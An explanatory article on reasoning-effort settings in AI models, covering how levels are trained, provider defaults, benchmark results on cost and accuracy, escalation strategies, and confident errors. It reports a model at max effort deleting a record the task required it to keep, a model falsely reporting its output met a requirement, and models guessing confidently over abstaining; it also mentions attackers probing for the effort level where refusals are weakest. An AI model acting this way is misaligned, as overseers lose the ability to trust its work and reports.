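# Reasoning-effort settings in AI models: how they can mislead or be gamed, and how developers have responded

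## What does a reasoning-effort setting control, and who sets it?

A reasoning-effort setting controls how much reasoning and other work an AI model does on a request. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer such settings, with labels such as low, medium, high and max. Lower settings give faster and cheaper answers, while higher settings let the model do more work on hard problems. The person reading the answer often did not choose the setting and may not know what it was, so the setting raises questions of honesty and safety as well as price.

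Effort settings are a feature of reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate reasoning before their answer. Like other language models, they produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Raschka (2026) cautions in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* that "reasoning" here refers to the written working, whether or not the model reasons as people do. OpenAI's o1 made the approach popular in 2024. By July 2026, each of the three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had about five or six effort settings.

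Written reasoning can help because each token the model produces becomes part of the input for the next one. *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (Hallie, 2026) describes this in Anthropic's coding agent, where the model's earlier reasoning is part of the input when it starts writing code, just as a file would be.

Reasoning tokens are the units of text a model produces while reasoning. OpenAI says a single response can use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them, depending on the problem. Businesses that use OpenAI's models through its API, the interface that lets other software send requests, cannot read these tokens, but OpenAI reports their number and bills for them as output.

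### How a model learns what "low" and "high" mean

Developers have to train a model to respond to effort labels. Typing "low effort" into a model without this training will not reliably have the same effect. Raschka describes two main ways to do the training.

One is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, an automatic checker scores its final answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, the score was 1 for a correct answer in mathematics or code and 0 for an incorrect one, and the reasoning itself earned nothing. To teach effort, developers put a label in the prompt and add a charge for length. Raschka takes Inkling, a model from the company Thinking Machines, as an example. The company has not published its exact formula, but in outline the reward is:

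reward = score for the answer − λ(e) × number of tokens

Here e is the requested effort and λ(e) is the penalty per token at that effort. Suppose, for illustration, that a short attempt takes 2,000 tokens and is right 70% of the time, while a long one takes 10,000 tokens and is right 90% of the time. With a high-effort penalty of 0.00001 per token, the average reward is 0.68 for the short attempt and 0.80 for the long one, so training favours the long one. With a low-effort penalty of 0.0001, the averages are 0.50 and −0.10, so training favours the short one. The effort label therefore specifies a penalty per token rather than a particular level of accuracy.

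The other way is supervised fine-tuning, which means training on worked examples. Each example pairs a prompt that carries an effort label with a response that contains the desired amount of reasoning. Nvidia first trained the medium-effort mode of its Nemotron 3 Ultra this way, using examples that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B had generated in its own medium mode, and then refined it with reinforcement learning.

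Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, used a more elaborate method. Its researchers estimated a token budget for each training problem. On simple checkable tasks, a correct answer within the budget earned 1, a wrong answer within it earned 0, and any answer over it earned −1, so a short wrong answer scored higher than a correct one that ran too long. The researchers trained a max-effort version with a generous budget, then lowered the budget to train high-effort and low-effort versions. They did this separately for general tasks, general agents and coding agents, then merged the nine resulting specialist models into one.

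Academic and open-source work has aimed at explicit trade-offs between token use and performance. He, Yuan and colleagues (2025) published ThinkDial, a training recipe whose medium mode halves the number of tokens while lowering performance by less than 10%. The large American developers disclose much less. OpenAI has not explained how it trained the levels of GPT-5.6. In its open gpt-oss models, the level is set by a line in the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a user's message. Raschka presumes the closed models work similarly.

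### Labels, token budgets and adaptive thinking

An effort label differs from a fixed allowance of tokens. Google has used both. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, developers could set a "thinking budget" of between 128 and 32,768 tokens, which Google Cloud's *Thinking* describes as a soft limit that the model might not match exactly. Google switched to levels with Gemini 3. Its *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* describes them as relative guidelines and does not guarantee token counts. Anthropic's *Effort* likewise defines effort as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget".

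The vagueness is useful because a relative setting leaves the model to judge how hard the problem is. *E1*, a 2025 paper on training models to follow an effort setting, points out that a user who specifies an absolute number of tokens needs to know the difficulty in advance.

A developer can set a hard cap on the total output of a response. The provider's software stops the model when it reaches the cap, whether or not it has finished. This protects a budget but does not make the model plan for a shorter answer. Google's *Gemini thinking* warns that a model that reaches the cap while reasoning may return a truncated or empty answer, and that Google still charges for the reasoning. OpenAI gives the same warning and advises developers to reserve at least 25,000 tokens when they start experimenting.

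The amount of reasoning still varies within a level. Under adaptive thinking, the model decides on each turn whether to reason and how much. Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking* recommends it for workloads that mix trivial and complex requests. On Claude Fable 5.2 it is always on, and a developer who tries to send a fixed thinking budget gets an error. Google calls this dynamic thinking, and OpenAI's models also use fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on complex ones at the same setting. Google Cloud's *思考型*, a guide to its thinking models, tells developers that a model may answer some requests without thinking even when they have set a level.

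A router is software that does a related job from outside the model, deciding which model or reasoning mode handles a request. It may send two questions typed into the same box to different models, whereas with adaptive thinking the same model receives every request and varies its own work.

### Effort as the amount of work

In an agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a file reader or a test runner, the setting changes more than reasoning. Hallie says it also affects how many files Claude reads, how much it verifies, and how far it gets through a task before checking in with the user. At low effort, Claude tends to ask for more context instead of using tokens to find it. In one illustration of the same prompt at two levels, the higher-effort run generated roughly seven times as many tokens.

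According to Anthropic's documentation, its models make fewer tool calls at lower effort levels, combine several operations into one, and act without explaining a plan first. At higher levels they may make more calls, explain the plan before acting, and summarise their changes in detail. At low effort, Claude Haiku 5.5, the company's small model, is more likely to skip a search or a check, or to stop early, when it is working from a long agent prompt.

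These omissions matter more than shorter reasoning alone, because a model that has not opened the relevant file cannot make up for it by reasoning more about the others. Its final message may look much the same as if it had opened the file. Anthropic notes that effort barely changes the length of replies on Claude Fable 5.2.

### From the user's choice to the answer

When someone asks a coding tool to fix a failing test, the tool may let them choose an effort level from a menu. If they don't choose one, the tool uses the default level its maker has set.

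The menu's labels may differ from those in the provider's API. For GPT-5.2 Pro, the ChatGPT website offered "Standard" and "Extended" thinking time. One customer asked on OpenAI's forum, in a thread titled *Which API thinking_effort levels map to GPT-5.2 Pro "Standard" vs "Extended"*, whether these meant medium and high or high and extra-high.

The tool then combines the user's message, its own instructions, the conversation so far and any open files into one request to the API, with the effort level as a parameter. If the tool's maker leaves the parameter out, the provider's default for that model applies. Some businesses send their requests through an intermediary, such as Vercel's gateway, that translates between providers' formats. When Vercel's gateway translates a request for a Gemini 3 model, it keeps "low" but changes every other effort level to "high", so a developer who wants medium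 has to use Google's own parameter instead.

The provider gives the model the effort level as input along with the prompt. The model reads files, runs the test, reasons between these steps, and stops when its work is as thorough as it was trained to be at that level. The user gets the answer. Whoever made the API request, usually the business, also gets the count of reasoning tokens if the provider reports one.

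Users can change the reasoning-effort setting if the product has a menu for it. The business that builds on the model can set one level for all its users, and it has a reason to prefer a low one because it pays for the tokens. OpenAI and Anthropic also let developers change the level partway through a conversation.

The provider decides how much work each label stands for and chooses the default, which has often changed between models. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.5 Flash* announced that the default had changed from high to medium. According to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type* reference page, OpenAI's earlier reasoning models defaulted to medium, but GPT-5.1 defaulted to no reasoning. Anthropic's *Migration guide* describes a change in the other direction. If a developer left the relevant field empty, requests ran without thinking on Claude Opus 4.8 but run with adaptive thinking on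 Claude Opus 5. In each case, a business that changed only the model's name in its code could get a different amount of reasoning. A provider can also change the default inside its own product, as Anthropic did with Claude Code in 2026.

Adaptive thinking lets the model choose how much effort to use on each request, within the level set by the other three parties.

### Settings and defaults in late 2026

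The table lists the API settings for the main current models whose developer guides state both the levels and the default. The OpenAI rows are based on OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* and the Anthropic rows on Anthropic's effort guide, both as of late November 2026. The Google rows are based on Google Cloud's guide as of late October. "Xhigh" is the usual API spelling of extra-high.

| Developer | Model | Levels | Default |
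|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Sol | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra | none, low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | high |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | high |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 5.5 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |
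| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | low, medium, high | medium |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | low, medium, high | medium |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | minimal, low, medium, high | minimal |

*Using GPT-6* gives no default effort level for GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model it covers. Neither that model nor its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, accepts "none". OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models have a second control, a choice between standard and pro mode. Pro mode does more work on each request and is set independently of the effort level, so the same model does more work at "medium" in pro mode than at "medium" in standard mode.

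Medium is the most common default in the table, but Anthropic's models vary. Earlier Opus models defaulted to high, so a request with no level set runs one step lower on Claude Opus 5.5 than on Claude Opus 5.

### The same word for different amounts

An effort label marks a position on one model's scale, and scales differ between models. "High" is the top setting on Gemini 4 Argon but the third of five on Claude Fable 5.2. Scales can also change between versions of one developer's models. Anthropic warns that the same level produces a different amount of thinking on Claude Sonnet 5.5 than on Claude Sonnet 5, and advises customers to test again before carrying a setting over. It also describes Claude Sonnet 5 at medium as comparable to Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high.

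The arbitrariness of effort-level names is easy to see in Inkling, whose underlying scale is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. Thinking Machines' *Thinking effort* assigns 0.3 to low, 0.6 to medium, 0.9 to high and 0.99 to xhigh, and warns that OpenAI- or Anthropic-compatible APIs may assign different numbers to the same names.

Some labels have no counterpart on another model. Raschka reports that Kimi K3 has low, high and max but no medium, and Google Cloud lists nothing above high for Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the two models share only low and high. Software that translates settings between models can also substitute one level for another. A request for medium through the shared effort setting of Vercel's gateway, for example, runs at high on a Gemini 3 model. A chart comparing several models "at medium" would match only the levels requested, and the amount of work each model did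 could differ widely.

A reasoning-effort setting misleads people when they infer something false about an answer from it, even if nobody intended this. For example, they might assume that "max" means the model has checked its work, or that "high" means the same thing at two providers. People game the setting when they pick or change it to gain an advantage that others cannot see. A business might demonstrate its product at high effort and serve customers at low effort. An attacker might look for the level at which a model is least likely to refuse a harmful request.

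## Does a higher setting give a better answer?

A higher setting usually gives better answers on average, although some models stop improving at medium and a few get worse. It raises the cost more reliably than it improves the quality. On any single task, a model can fail at a high setting where it would have succeeded at a low one, and the user would not know.

The most detailed evidence is in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), which compares what eight models solved and what they cost at different effort levels.

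### Eight models on four benchmarks

Sun and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, and four open-weight models (GLM-5.2, Inkling, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash), which anyone can download and run. For each model, they changed the effort level and kept the tasks, prompts and agent software the same.

Two of their benchmarks, or standard test sets, consist of single questions. AIME 2026 has 30 competition mathematics problems, and each model tried each problem ten times at every level. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, with four attempts at each. The other two benchmarks test agents on longer tasks. Terminal-Bench has 89 command-line tasks. The researchers also used 44 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, which involves repairing real software projects. Agent runs are expensive, so each model got one run per task at each level. The researchers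 also skipped the max setting on the OpenAI and Anthropic models because of its price.

Average scores mostly rose with effort. On AIME, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 75.7% at low and 96.7% at extra-high, and seven of the eight models scored higher at their top tested setting than at their lowest reasoning setting. Luna also rose from 49.4% to 70.8% on Terminal-Bench, but Kimi K3's score on that benchmark rose from 77.5% at low to 80.9% at high, then fell to 73.0% at max.

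Sun and colleagues also compared which tasks a model solved at each level, because an average does not show this. Here, *s*(low) and *s*(high) are the sets of tasks a model solves at low and high effort. If more effort only ever added solutions, every task in *s*(low) would also be in *s*(high), written *s*(low) ⊆ *s*(high). The exceptions, solved at low effort but not at high, form the set *s*(low) \ *s*(high).

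Suppose a model faces six tasks, A to F. At low effort it solves A, B and C. At high effort it solves A, B, D and E. Its score rises from three to four, but it no longer solves C, so someone who only needed C would have done better with low effort.

Real results look like this example. On GPQA, counting a question as solved if any of the four attempts was right, Inkling solved 16 more questions at medium than at low, but it also failed five questions at medium that it had solved at low. On Terminal-Bench, all eight models lost at least one task between their lowest and highest settings. GPT-5.6 Sol lost eight tasks and gained five when moving from high to extra-high, so its total fell from 76 to 73 of the 89 tasks.

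### What chance can explain

The same model at the same setting can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, so chance alone can make it fail a task at high effort that it solved at low. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of solving each of 100 tasks at low and an 80% chance at high. The chance that it solves a given task at low but fails it at high is 0.7 × 0.2, or 14%, and the chance of the opposite is 0.3 × 0.8, or 24%. With one run at each level, the model would lose about 14 tasks and gain about 24 at the higher setting, even though that setting improved its chances on every task.

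Sun and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, where they write that the reversals occur "at rates comparable to chance". They therefore report the reversals as observed, without claiming that higher effort made any task harder. GPT-5.6 Sol's drop from 76 to 73 is weak evidence for the same reason. If each of the 13 tasks whose results changed had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as eight to five would occur more than half the time.

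The researchers tried a stricter comparison using published results from DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software tasks with four runs per task at each effort level. They counted a task as lost only if the model solved it at least once at the lower level and failed all four runs at the higher one. All five models still lost at least one task at every step up in effort. Claude Sonnet 5 lost 12 tasks and gained 7 between high and extra-high, so the number it solved at least once fell from 90 to 85.

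Running a task four times at each level reduces the role of chance but doesn't remove it. Suppose a model solves a task 30% of the time at both levels. It has a 76% chance of succeeding at least once in four runs at the lower level, and a 24% chance of failing all four at the higher level. The task would therefore look lost at the higher level about 18% of the time, even though the model is equally likely to solve it at both.

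Whatever causes the reversals, a person who runs a task once at extra-high may fail where a lower setting would have succeeded. The reversals do not show that extra-high is worse than high on average, or that a particular task suits low effort. Showing either would take many runs of the same tasks at the settings being compared.

### Where effort raises the average

Some of the largest gains come from long jobs in which an agent has to find out how something works before acting. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) simulated a New York food-delivery company with 7.5 billion rows of business records. It gave agents 210 jobs, such as banning fraudulent accounts and forecasting costs, and scored many of the jobs by how the agent's decision would have affected the simulated business.

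Raising the setting from low to extra-high nearly doubled Claude Opus 5.5's score, from about 33 to 59.5 out of 100. It gained 17.0 points from low to medium, 5.9 from medium to high and 4.0 from high to extra-high. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained 14.9 and 11.5 points over the last two steps, and OpenAI's GPT-6 models also improved at every step.

Other companies' models gained less from higher settings. Gemini 3.8 Flash gained 8.6 points from low to medium and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max gained 5.2, but neither showed a detectable gain beyond medium. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 changed by less than 2 points past medium, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score changed only at extra-high. Tomitsuka and colleagues ran each task once per setting, as Sun and colleagues did with their agents. But an average over 210 tasks varies much less than the result of a single task. Their margins of error on a model's score range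 from about 2 to 8 points, so Opus's 17-point change is firmer evidence than its 4-point change.

Anthropic's own figures show that raising the effort setting can improve results a lot or barely at all. Martin (2026) reports in *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* that Claude Fable 5 solved 11.5% of a set of 50 very hard programming tasks at low effort and 30.9% at max, while the cost per task rose from $5.35 to $19.00. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult expert questions, Claude Fable 5.1 rose from about 53% at low to about 61% at max. The final step to max cost 46% more and added about half a point, which was within the noise between runs.

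### When more reasoning does not help

Raising the effort setting can improve one model's score and lower another's. *CaveBench* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) showed models a series of images from inside a simulated physical apparatus and asked what someone outside had done to it at each of six steps. An answer counted only if all six steps were right. On 200 questions, GPT-6.1 Sol's score rose from 59.5% at low effort to 74.0% at high effort, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell from 15.5% to 8.0%, or from 31 correct answers to 16.

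The effect also differed between kinds of apparatus. GPT-6.1 Sol's score on swinging pendulums rose from 40% to 100%, but its score on an apparatus that shows stress through coloured patterns fell from 70% to 50%. Each apparatus had only ten questions, so the fall amounts to two answers. Lin and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a model at higher effort may attend to more details of an image but misinterpret them, and then carry those mistakes into its conclusion.

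In web research, a model cannot make up for missing facts by reasoning more. Saxton (2026), in *Effort is not a difficulty setting*, quotes a February 2026 study by FutureSearch, a company that builds research and forecasting agents. Across more than 150 research tasks, three of the four top models it compared had "equal or worse scores while costing significantly more" at higher effort. According to FutureSearch, finding information limited the results more than depth of reasoning did.

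That result has not held for the models FutureSearch has tested since. Its June 2026 leaderboard, based on 169 tasks, lists eight models at both low and high effort, and six of them scored better at high.

| Model | Score at low | Score at high | Cost per task at low | Cost per task at high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.514 | 0.553 | $0.24 | $0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.504 | 0.549 | $0.27 | $0.46 |
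| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.537 | 0.548 | $0.43 | $0.46 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.487 | 0.540 | $0.23 | $0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.493 | 0.502 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.445 | 0.478 | $0.09 | $0.23 |
| GPT-5 | 0.496 | 0.481 | $0.25 | $0.39 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.498 | 0.479 | $0.10 | $0.14 |

The leaderboard gives no margins of error, and several of the differences are small. Claude Opus 4.8 scored lower at medium (0.474) than at low or high, which looks more like noise than a real dip. FutureSearch thought the gains were too modest to justify the top setting's price for its own customers. According to its *How Much Does Deep Research Cost?*, the company's "HIGH" effort level ran Claude Opus 4.6 at low effort by default.

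Improving an agent's search results can help it while using fewer tokens than raising its reasoning effort. In *Rerank Before You Reason*, Sharifymoghaddam and Lin (2026) studied agents that search a large collection of documents. More reasoning effort often improved the agents' performance but used more tokens. Reranking, which sorts the search results by relevance before the agent reads them, consistently improved the results the agent received.

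Martin advises Anthropic's customers that they can set effort too high as well as too low. If effort is too low, Claude may answer from the first search result when the third had the right information. If it is too high, Claude may keep deliberating after it has run out of evidence, which adds cost and can make the answer worse. Martin recommends that customers run their own tasks at several effort levels. If the scores barely change, and the model isn't already getting every task right, a shortage of reasoning is not the problem.

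Saxton ran a similar test on one mid-priced model, using one code-repair task and ten mathematics and counting problems. All 18 runs, across the low, medium and high settings, got full marks. On the code task, the high setting took about 50% longer than the low one. The tasks were too easy to show where effort helps, as Saxton points out, but many everyday requests are also easy.

Missing information limits agents on hard tasks as well. In one family of Argo-Bench tasks, the agent must decide where to cut $9.6 million from courier bonuses. At extra-high effort, GPT-6 Astra carried out a careful statistical analysis aimed at the wrong goal and scored 0. When Tomitsuka and colleagues added a hint about what the bonuses were for and what data existed, the average score on these tasks across all models and settings rose from 18.5 to 61.7. Raising Opus 5.5 from low to extra-high effort improved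 its score on the whole benchmark by less than that.

Extra effort can also go into more trial and error. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tools with meaningless names, so they had to learn by trial what each one did. Some tests also swapped the names partway through, and an agent that had kept track could have worked out the new names from the old ones. Toh and colleagues found that higher reasoning modes completed more tasks, but through longer exhaustive searches that used many more tokens, not through better deduction.

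Sun and colleagues also found that, at higher effort, agents spent more of their work on checking and more often looked for existing solutions. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 solved at both the lowest and highest effort, its average number of checking steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3. On tasks it failed at both settings, the average rose from 4.3 to 5.5. In another task, GLM-5.2 had to remove sensitive material from a software project, and its lower-effort run passed. Its max-effort run did more checking, but it also rewrote the project's history and deleted a record that the task required it to keep.

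### What the extra effort costs

To measure the waste on easy work, Sun and colleagues looked only at the tasks that a model solved at every setting. A higher setting cannot improve the result on these tasks, so any extra spending is wasted. The highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest, though most of the ratios in the paper are smaller. On Terminal-Bench, extra-high cost 2.5 times as much as low for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3 times as much for Claude Sonnet 5. On SWE-Bench Pro, Sol's average cost rose from 27 cents to $1.24.

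These ratios describe the easier tasks, because the comparison excludes any task that only the top setting can solve. They are still evidence against the idea that a model at a high setting will recognise an easy problem and stop early. Sun and colleagues describe effort as closer to a fixed multiplier on the work than to a budget the model draws on as needed.

Much of the increase comes from the input. An agent calls the model many times, and each call processes the whole record of the run so far. On the SWE-Bench Pro tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 14.7 calls per run at low and 28.4 at extra-high, and the average input charge per run rose from 17 cents to 60 cents.

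For the same reason, an agent can cost more to run with reasoning set to "none" than at low. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 calls on tasks that it could complete in 5.4 calls at low. The extra rereading cost far more than was saved on reasoning tokens, so the total cost was 4.58 times as high.

Sun and colleagues also estimated the cost of waiting by multiplying the time a model takes to generate its tokens by $33.54, the average hourly wage in the United States. Including this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's cost per SWE-Bench Pro task from $1.24 to $4.62. The estimate assumes that the user does nothing else while waiting, so it overstates the cost for anyone who does other work.

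### A purchase the buyer cannot judge

Economists call something a credence good when the buyer cannot tell, even afterwards, how much of it they needed. The idea goes back to a 1973 paper by Michael Darby and Edi Karni, and car repair is a common example. If a mechanic replaces an expensive part and the car runs again, the owner cannot tell whether a cheaper repair would have worked too.

Sun and colleagues argue that reasoning effort is a credence good, meaning that buyers cannot fully judge its value even after using it. When a model solves a task at max, the user cannot tell whether a lower setting would have been enough, nor can they tell after a failure at low whether max would have succeeded. The reasoning itself is usually hidden, so the user cannot check it for padding. Running the task again at another level would cost as much as many users hoped to save, and because results vary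 from run to run, a single repeat would not be enough to compare the two levels.

The comparison with the mechanic is imperfect, since the user or the business often picks the effort level. But the provider decides how much work each level involves, and earns more when the model uses more tokens. Sun and colleagues want providers to make reasoning charges verifiable, but they recognise that an accurate bill would not show whether the work was needed.

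Unlike a single user, a business that handles thousands of similar requests can run a sample with known answers at each effort level and compare the average results, as Martin recommends. It can then choose a sensible setting for these requests overall, but it still cannot tell whether the effort on any particular request was worth paying for.

### Starting low and escalating after a failed check

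Sun and colleagues gave models a task description and asked them to pick the lowest reasoning-effort setting that would be enough to solve it. The models' choices had no consistent advantage over random ones.

They recommend an alternative they call naïve laddering. The model tries the task at its lowest reasoning setting, and something outside the model, such as software tests, checks the result. If the result fails, the model starts again at its highest setting, and the user pays for both attempts.

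The saving depends on how often the cheap attempt works. Let *p* be the share of tasks that the low setting solves, and let *c*(low) and *c*(high) be the costs of a run at each level. The average cost per task is then:

average cost = *c*(low) + (1 − *p*) × *c*(high)

If a low run costs $0.30, a high run costs $1.20 and low solves 60% of the tasks, laddering costs an average of $0.30 + 0.4 × $1.20, or $0.78, per task, compared with $1.20 for always using high. Laddering saves money whenever the share of tasks that low solves is greater than the cost of a low run divided by the cost of a high run, which here is 25%. The real saving tends to be smaller, because the tasks that need a second attempt are harder and cost more than average to run.

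Compared with always using the top setting, laddering cut the median model's inference cost by 25.3% on AIME, 41.5% on GPQA and 15.5% on a version of SWE-Bench Pro from which the researchers had removed the stored solutions. On Terminal-Bench, it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut its cost by 17.4%. Kimi K3's success rate rose from 73.0% to 84.3%, and its cost fell by 30.5%. But four of the eight models cost more with laddering on Terminal-Bench, including DeepSeek V4 Flash, which cost 88.3% more.

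Sun and colleagues report that laddering matched or beat the top setting's success rate for every model on every benchmark, but their scoring method guaranteed this result. They used runs they had already recorded and counted a task as solved if either the low run or the high run had solved it, so the total could not be lower than the number the high run solved alone.

For a fairer comparison, the researchers used the DeepSWE results to see how the top setting would do with a second attempt too. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 59.6% of the tasks with two attempts at low, at an average cost of $1.69. It solved 76.8% with low followed by extra-high, for $3.80, and 79.9% with two attempts at extra-high, for $6.04. The three approaches ranked in the same order by success for the other four models. Laddering therefore gives most of the benefit of high effort at a lower price, but someone who cares only about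 success would use the top setting for both attempts.

Laddering from low to high effort depends on a check that can tell a right result from a wrong one. Suppose low solves 70 of 100 tasks, and high would solve 80, including 14 of the 30 that low fails. With a perfect check, laddering solves 84. If the check detects only half of the failures, 15 tasks get a second attempt, high solves about 7 of them, and the total is about 77, fewer than the 80 from using high from the start. The other 15 wrong answers reach the user marked as correct. If the check rejects a right answer, it adds the cost of a second run, which may replace that answer with a wrong one.

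A model's assessment of its own work is a poor substitute for an independent check. In a Terminal-Bench task about inserting DNA, GPT-5.6 Sol's highest-effort run reported that its output met a numerical requirement, but the benchmark's checker found that it did not. The low-effort run passed. A ladder that relied on the model's report would have accepted the wrong output.

A small experiment with Claude Opus 5 suggests that effort matters more when the model can't test its fixes. In *reasoning effort only matters without tests*, the software company Latitude describes giving the model six bugs to fix, with tests it could run without limit. The model succeeded in all 18 runs at each of the five levels, and max cost 1.9 times as much as low. The company then hid the tests for one bug and had the model try to fix it 13 times at each level. The model never succeeded at low or medium, but it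 succeeded once at high, 3 times at extra-high and 8 times at max. In the failed runs, it had usually diagnosed the fault correctly but then changed a part of the program that it should have left alone.

Latitude chose that bug because it was the only one in its set that had ever distinguished one model from another, so the results are weak evidence about bugs in general. They do suggest a limit on laddering. It is easiest to use when good tests exist, but low effort with those tests may then already be enough. Higher effort may matter much more when nobody can check the answer, and the user then has to decide whether to pay for it before seeing any result.

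## Does more reasoning produce confident errors, and do people trust them more?

More reasoning can produce more confident errors, mainly on questions that depend on remembering a fact. At high effort, a model may give a wrong answer to a question it would have declined at low effort. On problems a model can work out for itself, more reasoning tends to improve both its answers and its estimate of how reliable they are. Experiments have found that longer explanations raise people's confidence in an AI's answer even when the answer is no more accurate. There is evidence both that longer waits raise people's confidence and that they lower it.

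### Accuracy, calibration and abstention

A higher effort setting can improve a model's accuracy while making it abstain too rarely or express too much confidence. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. Abstention is declining to answer or responding "I don't know." Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is right on about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence.

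Suppose a model faces the same 100 questions at two effort levels:

| Effort | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30 | 20 | 50 | 29% |
| High | 35 | 50 | 15 | 77% |

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model either got wrong or declined to answer. It is 20 out of 70 at low effort and 50 out of 65 at high effort.

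An answer from this model is less reliable at high effort. The model gives 50 answers at low effort, of which 60% are right, and 85 at high effort, of which 41% are right. A benchmark that reported only accuracy across all questions would show an improvement from 30% to 35%.

The better effort level depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses *w* points, low effort scores 30 − 20*w* and high effort scores 35 − 50*w*. High effort scores higher only if *w* is less than one sixth. High effort might therefore suit someone guessing at a pub quiz, but not someone checking the dose of a medicine.

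These counts do not show whether the model is well calibrated. If it reported about 41% confidence in each high-effort answer, it would be well calibrated despite the 50 errors, and the user would know to check. If it reported 90% confidence, the user would have no warning.

### Questions that depend on recall

Real models have behaved much like this one on factual questions. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) gave 14 reasoning models factual questions from three benchmarks and did not let them look anything up. The researchers raised the effort setting on six models and the thinking budget on three. They made the other five, all open models, reason longer by adding "Wait" whenever a model would have stopped.

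The researchers told most of the models to answer only when sure, and otherwise to say "I don't know". GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 abstained on more than 80% of the questions under that instruction, so the researchers dropped the instruction for those two. Another model graded the answers, and in a sample of 300, its grades differed from human graders' in two cases.

Longer reasoning did little to improve accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest effort level as at its lowest, but its accuracy hardly changed. On FRAMES, a benchmark whose questions require combining several facts, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained 3 to 5 points from low to medium effort and did not improve further at high effort.

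Errors often increased. Zhao and colleagues measured wrong answers as a share of all questions, which would be 20% and 50% in the invented example. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, this share rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b.

The researchers looked at questions that a model got wrong at higher effort but not at lower effort, to find out where the new errors came from. On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b had declined to answer 95.0% of these questions at lower effort, and it had rarely replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

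Grok-3 mini and a small open model, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, made fewer errors on all three benchmarks when they reasoned for longer. Grok-3 mini's share of wrong answers on SimpleQA fell by 4.4 percentage points. But of the errors it avoided by reasoning for longer, 93.1% became abstentions and only the rest became correct answers. Extra reasoning therefore made some models more willing to answer and others more cautious, but didn't make either group much better at recalling facts.

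The written reasoning of gpt-oss-20b suggests how a guess can become an answer. The model was asked when a researcher had received an honour from a scientific association. At low effort, it considered a few possibilities and declined to answer. At high effort, it proposed "maybe in 2005", then wrote about checking the researcher's CV and the association's website, though it could open neither. It ended up "fairly sure" of 2005, which was wrong. Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for support for what they already believe.

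They also found that the eventual wrong answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through gpt-oss-20b's reasoning at low effort and 17.2% of the way through at high effort. This is weaker evidence of bias than it might seem, because longer reasoning would lower the percentage even if the model reached its guess no sooner. For example, a wrong answer that first appears after 100 tokens is halfway through a 200-token piece of reasoning but a tenth of the way through a 1,000-token one.

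Zhao and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why accuracy levels off. They consider arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, which nobody can deduce from the question. When a model reasons without tools, everything it writes comes from the question and from what it learned in training. Let *A* be the correct answer, *M* the trained model and *Y* what the model writes, and let *I* measure how much one thing reveals about another. Then:

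*I*(*A*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *M*)

Reasoning for longer gives the model no new information about the birthday, so it cannot supply a date that was missing from the training data.

Reasoning can still help a model retrieve something it has learned. Google's Gemini 2.5 models gained more than 6 points on SimpleQA when their thinking budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, because they often could not finish reasoning at the smallest budgets. Raising the budget to 2,048 tokens brought no further gain. A model that can search the web can also find information it never learned.

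### Why a model might guess

The limit explains why extra reasoning adds few right answers, but not why it makes a model more likely to answer. A well-calibrated model could reason longer, find nothing new and still abstain.

The way developers train and rank models may be one cause of confident errors. Under the right-or-wrong scoring used for DeepSeek-R1, "I don't know" earns 0, the same as a wrong answer. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, so training favours guessing.

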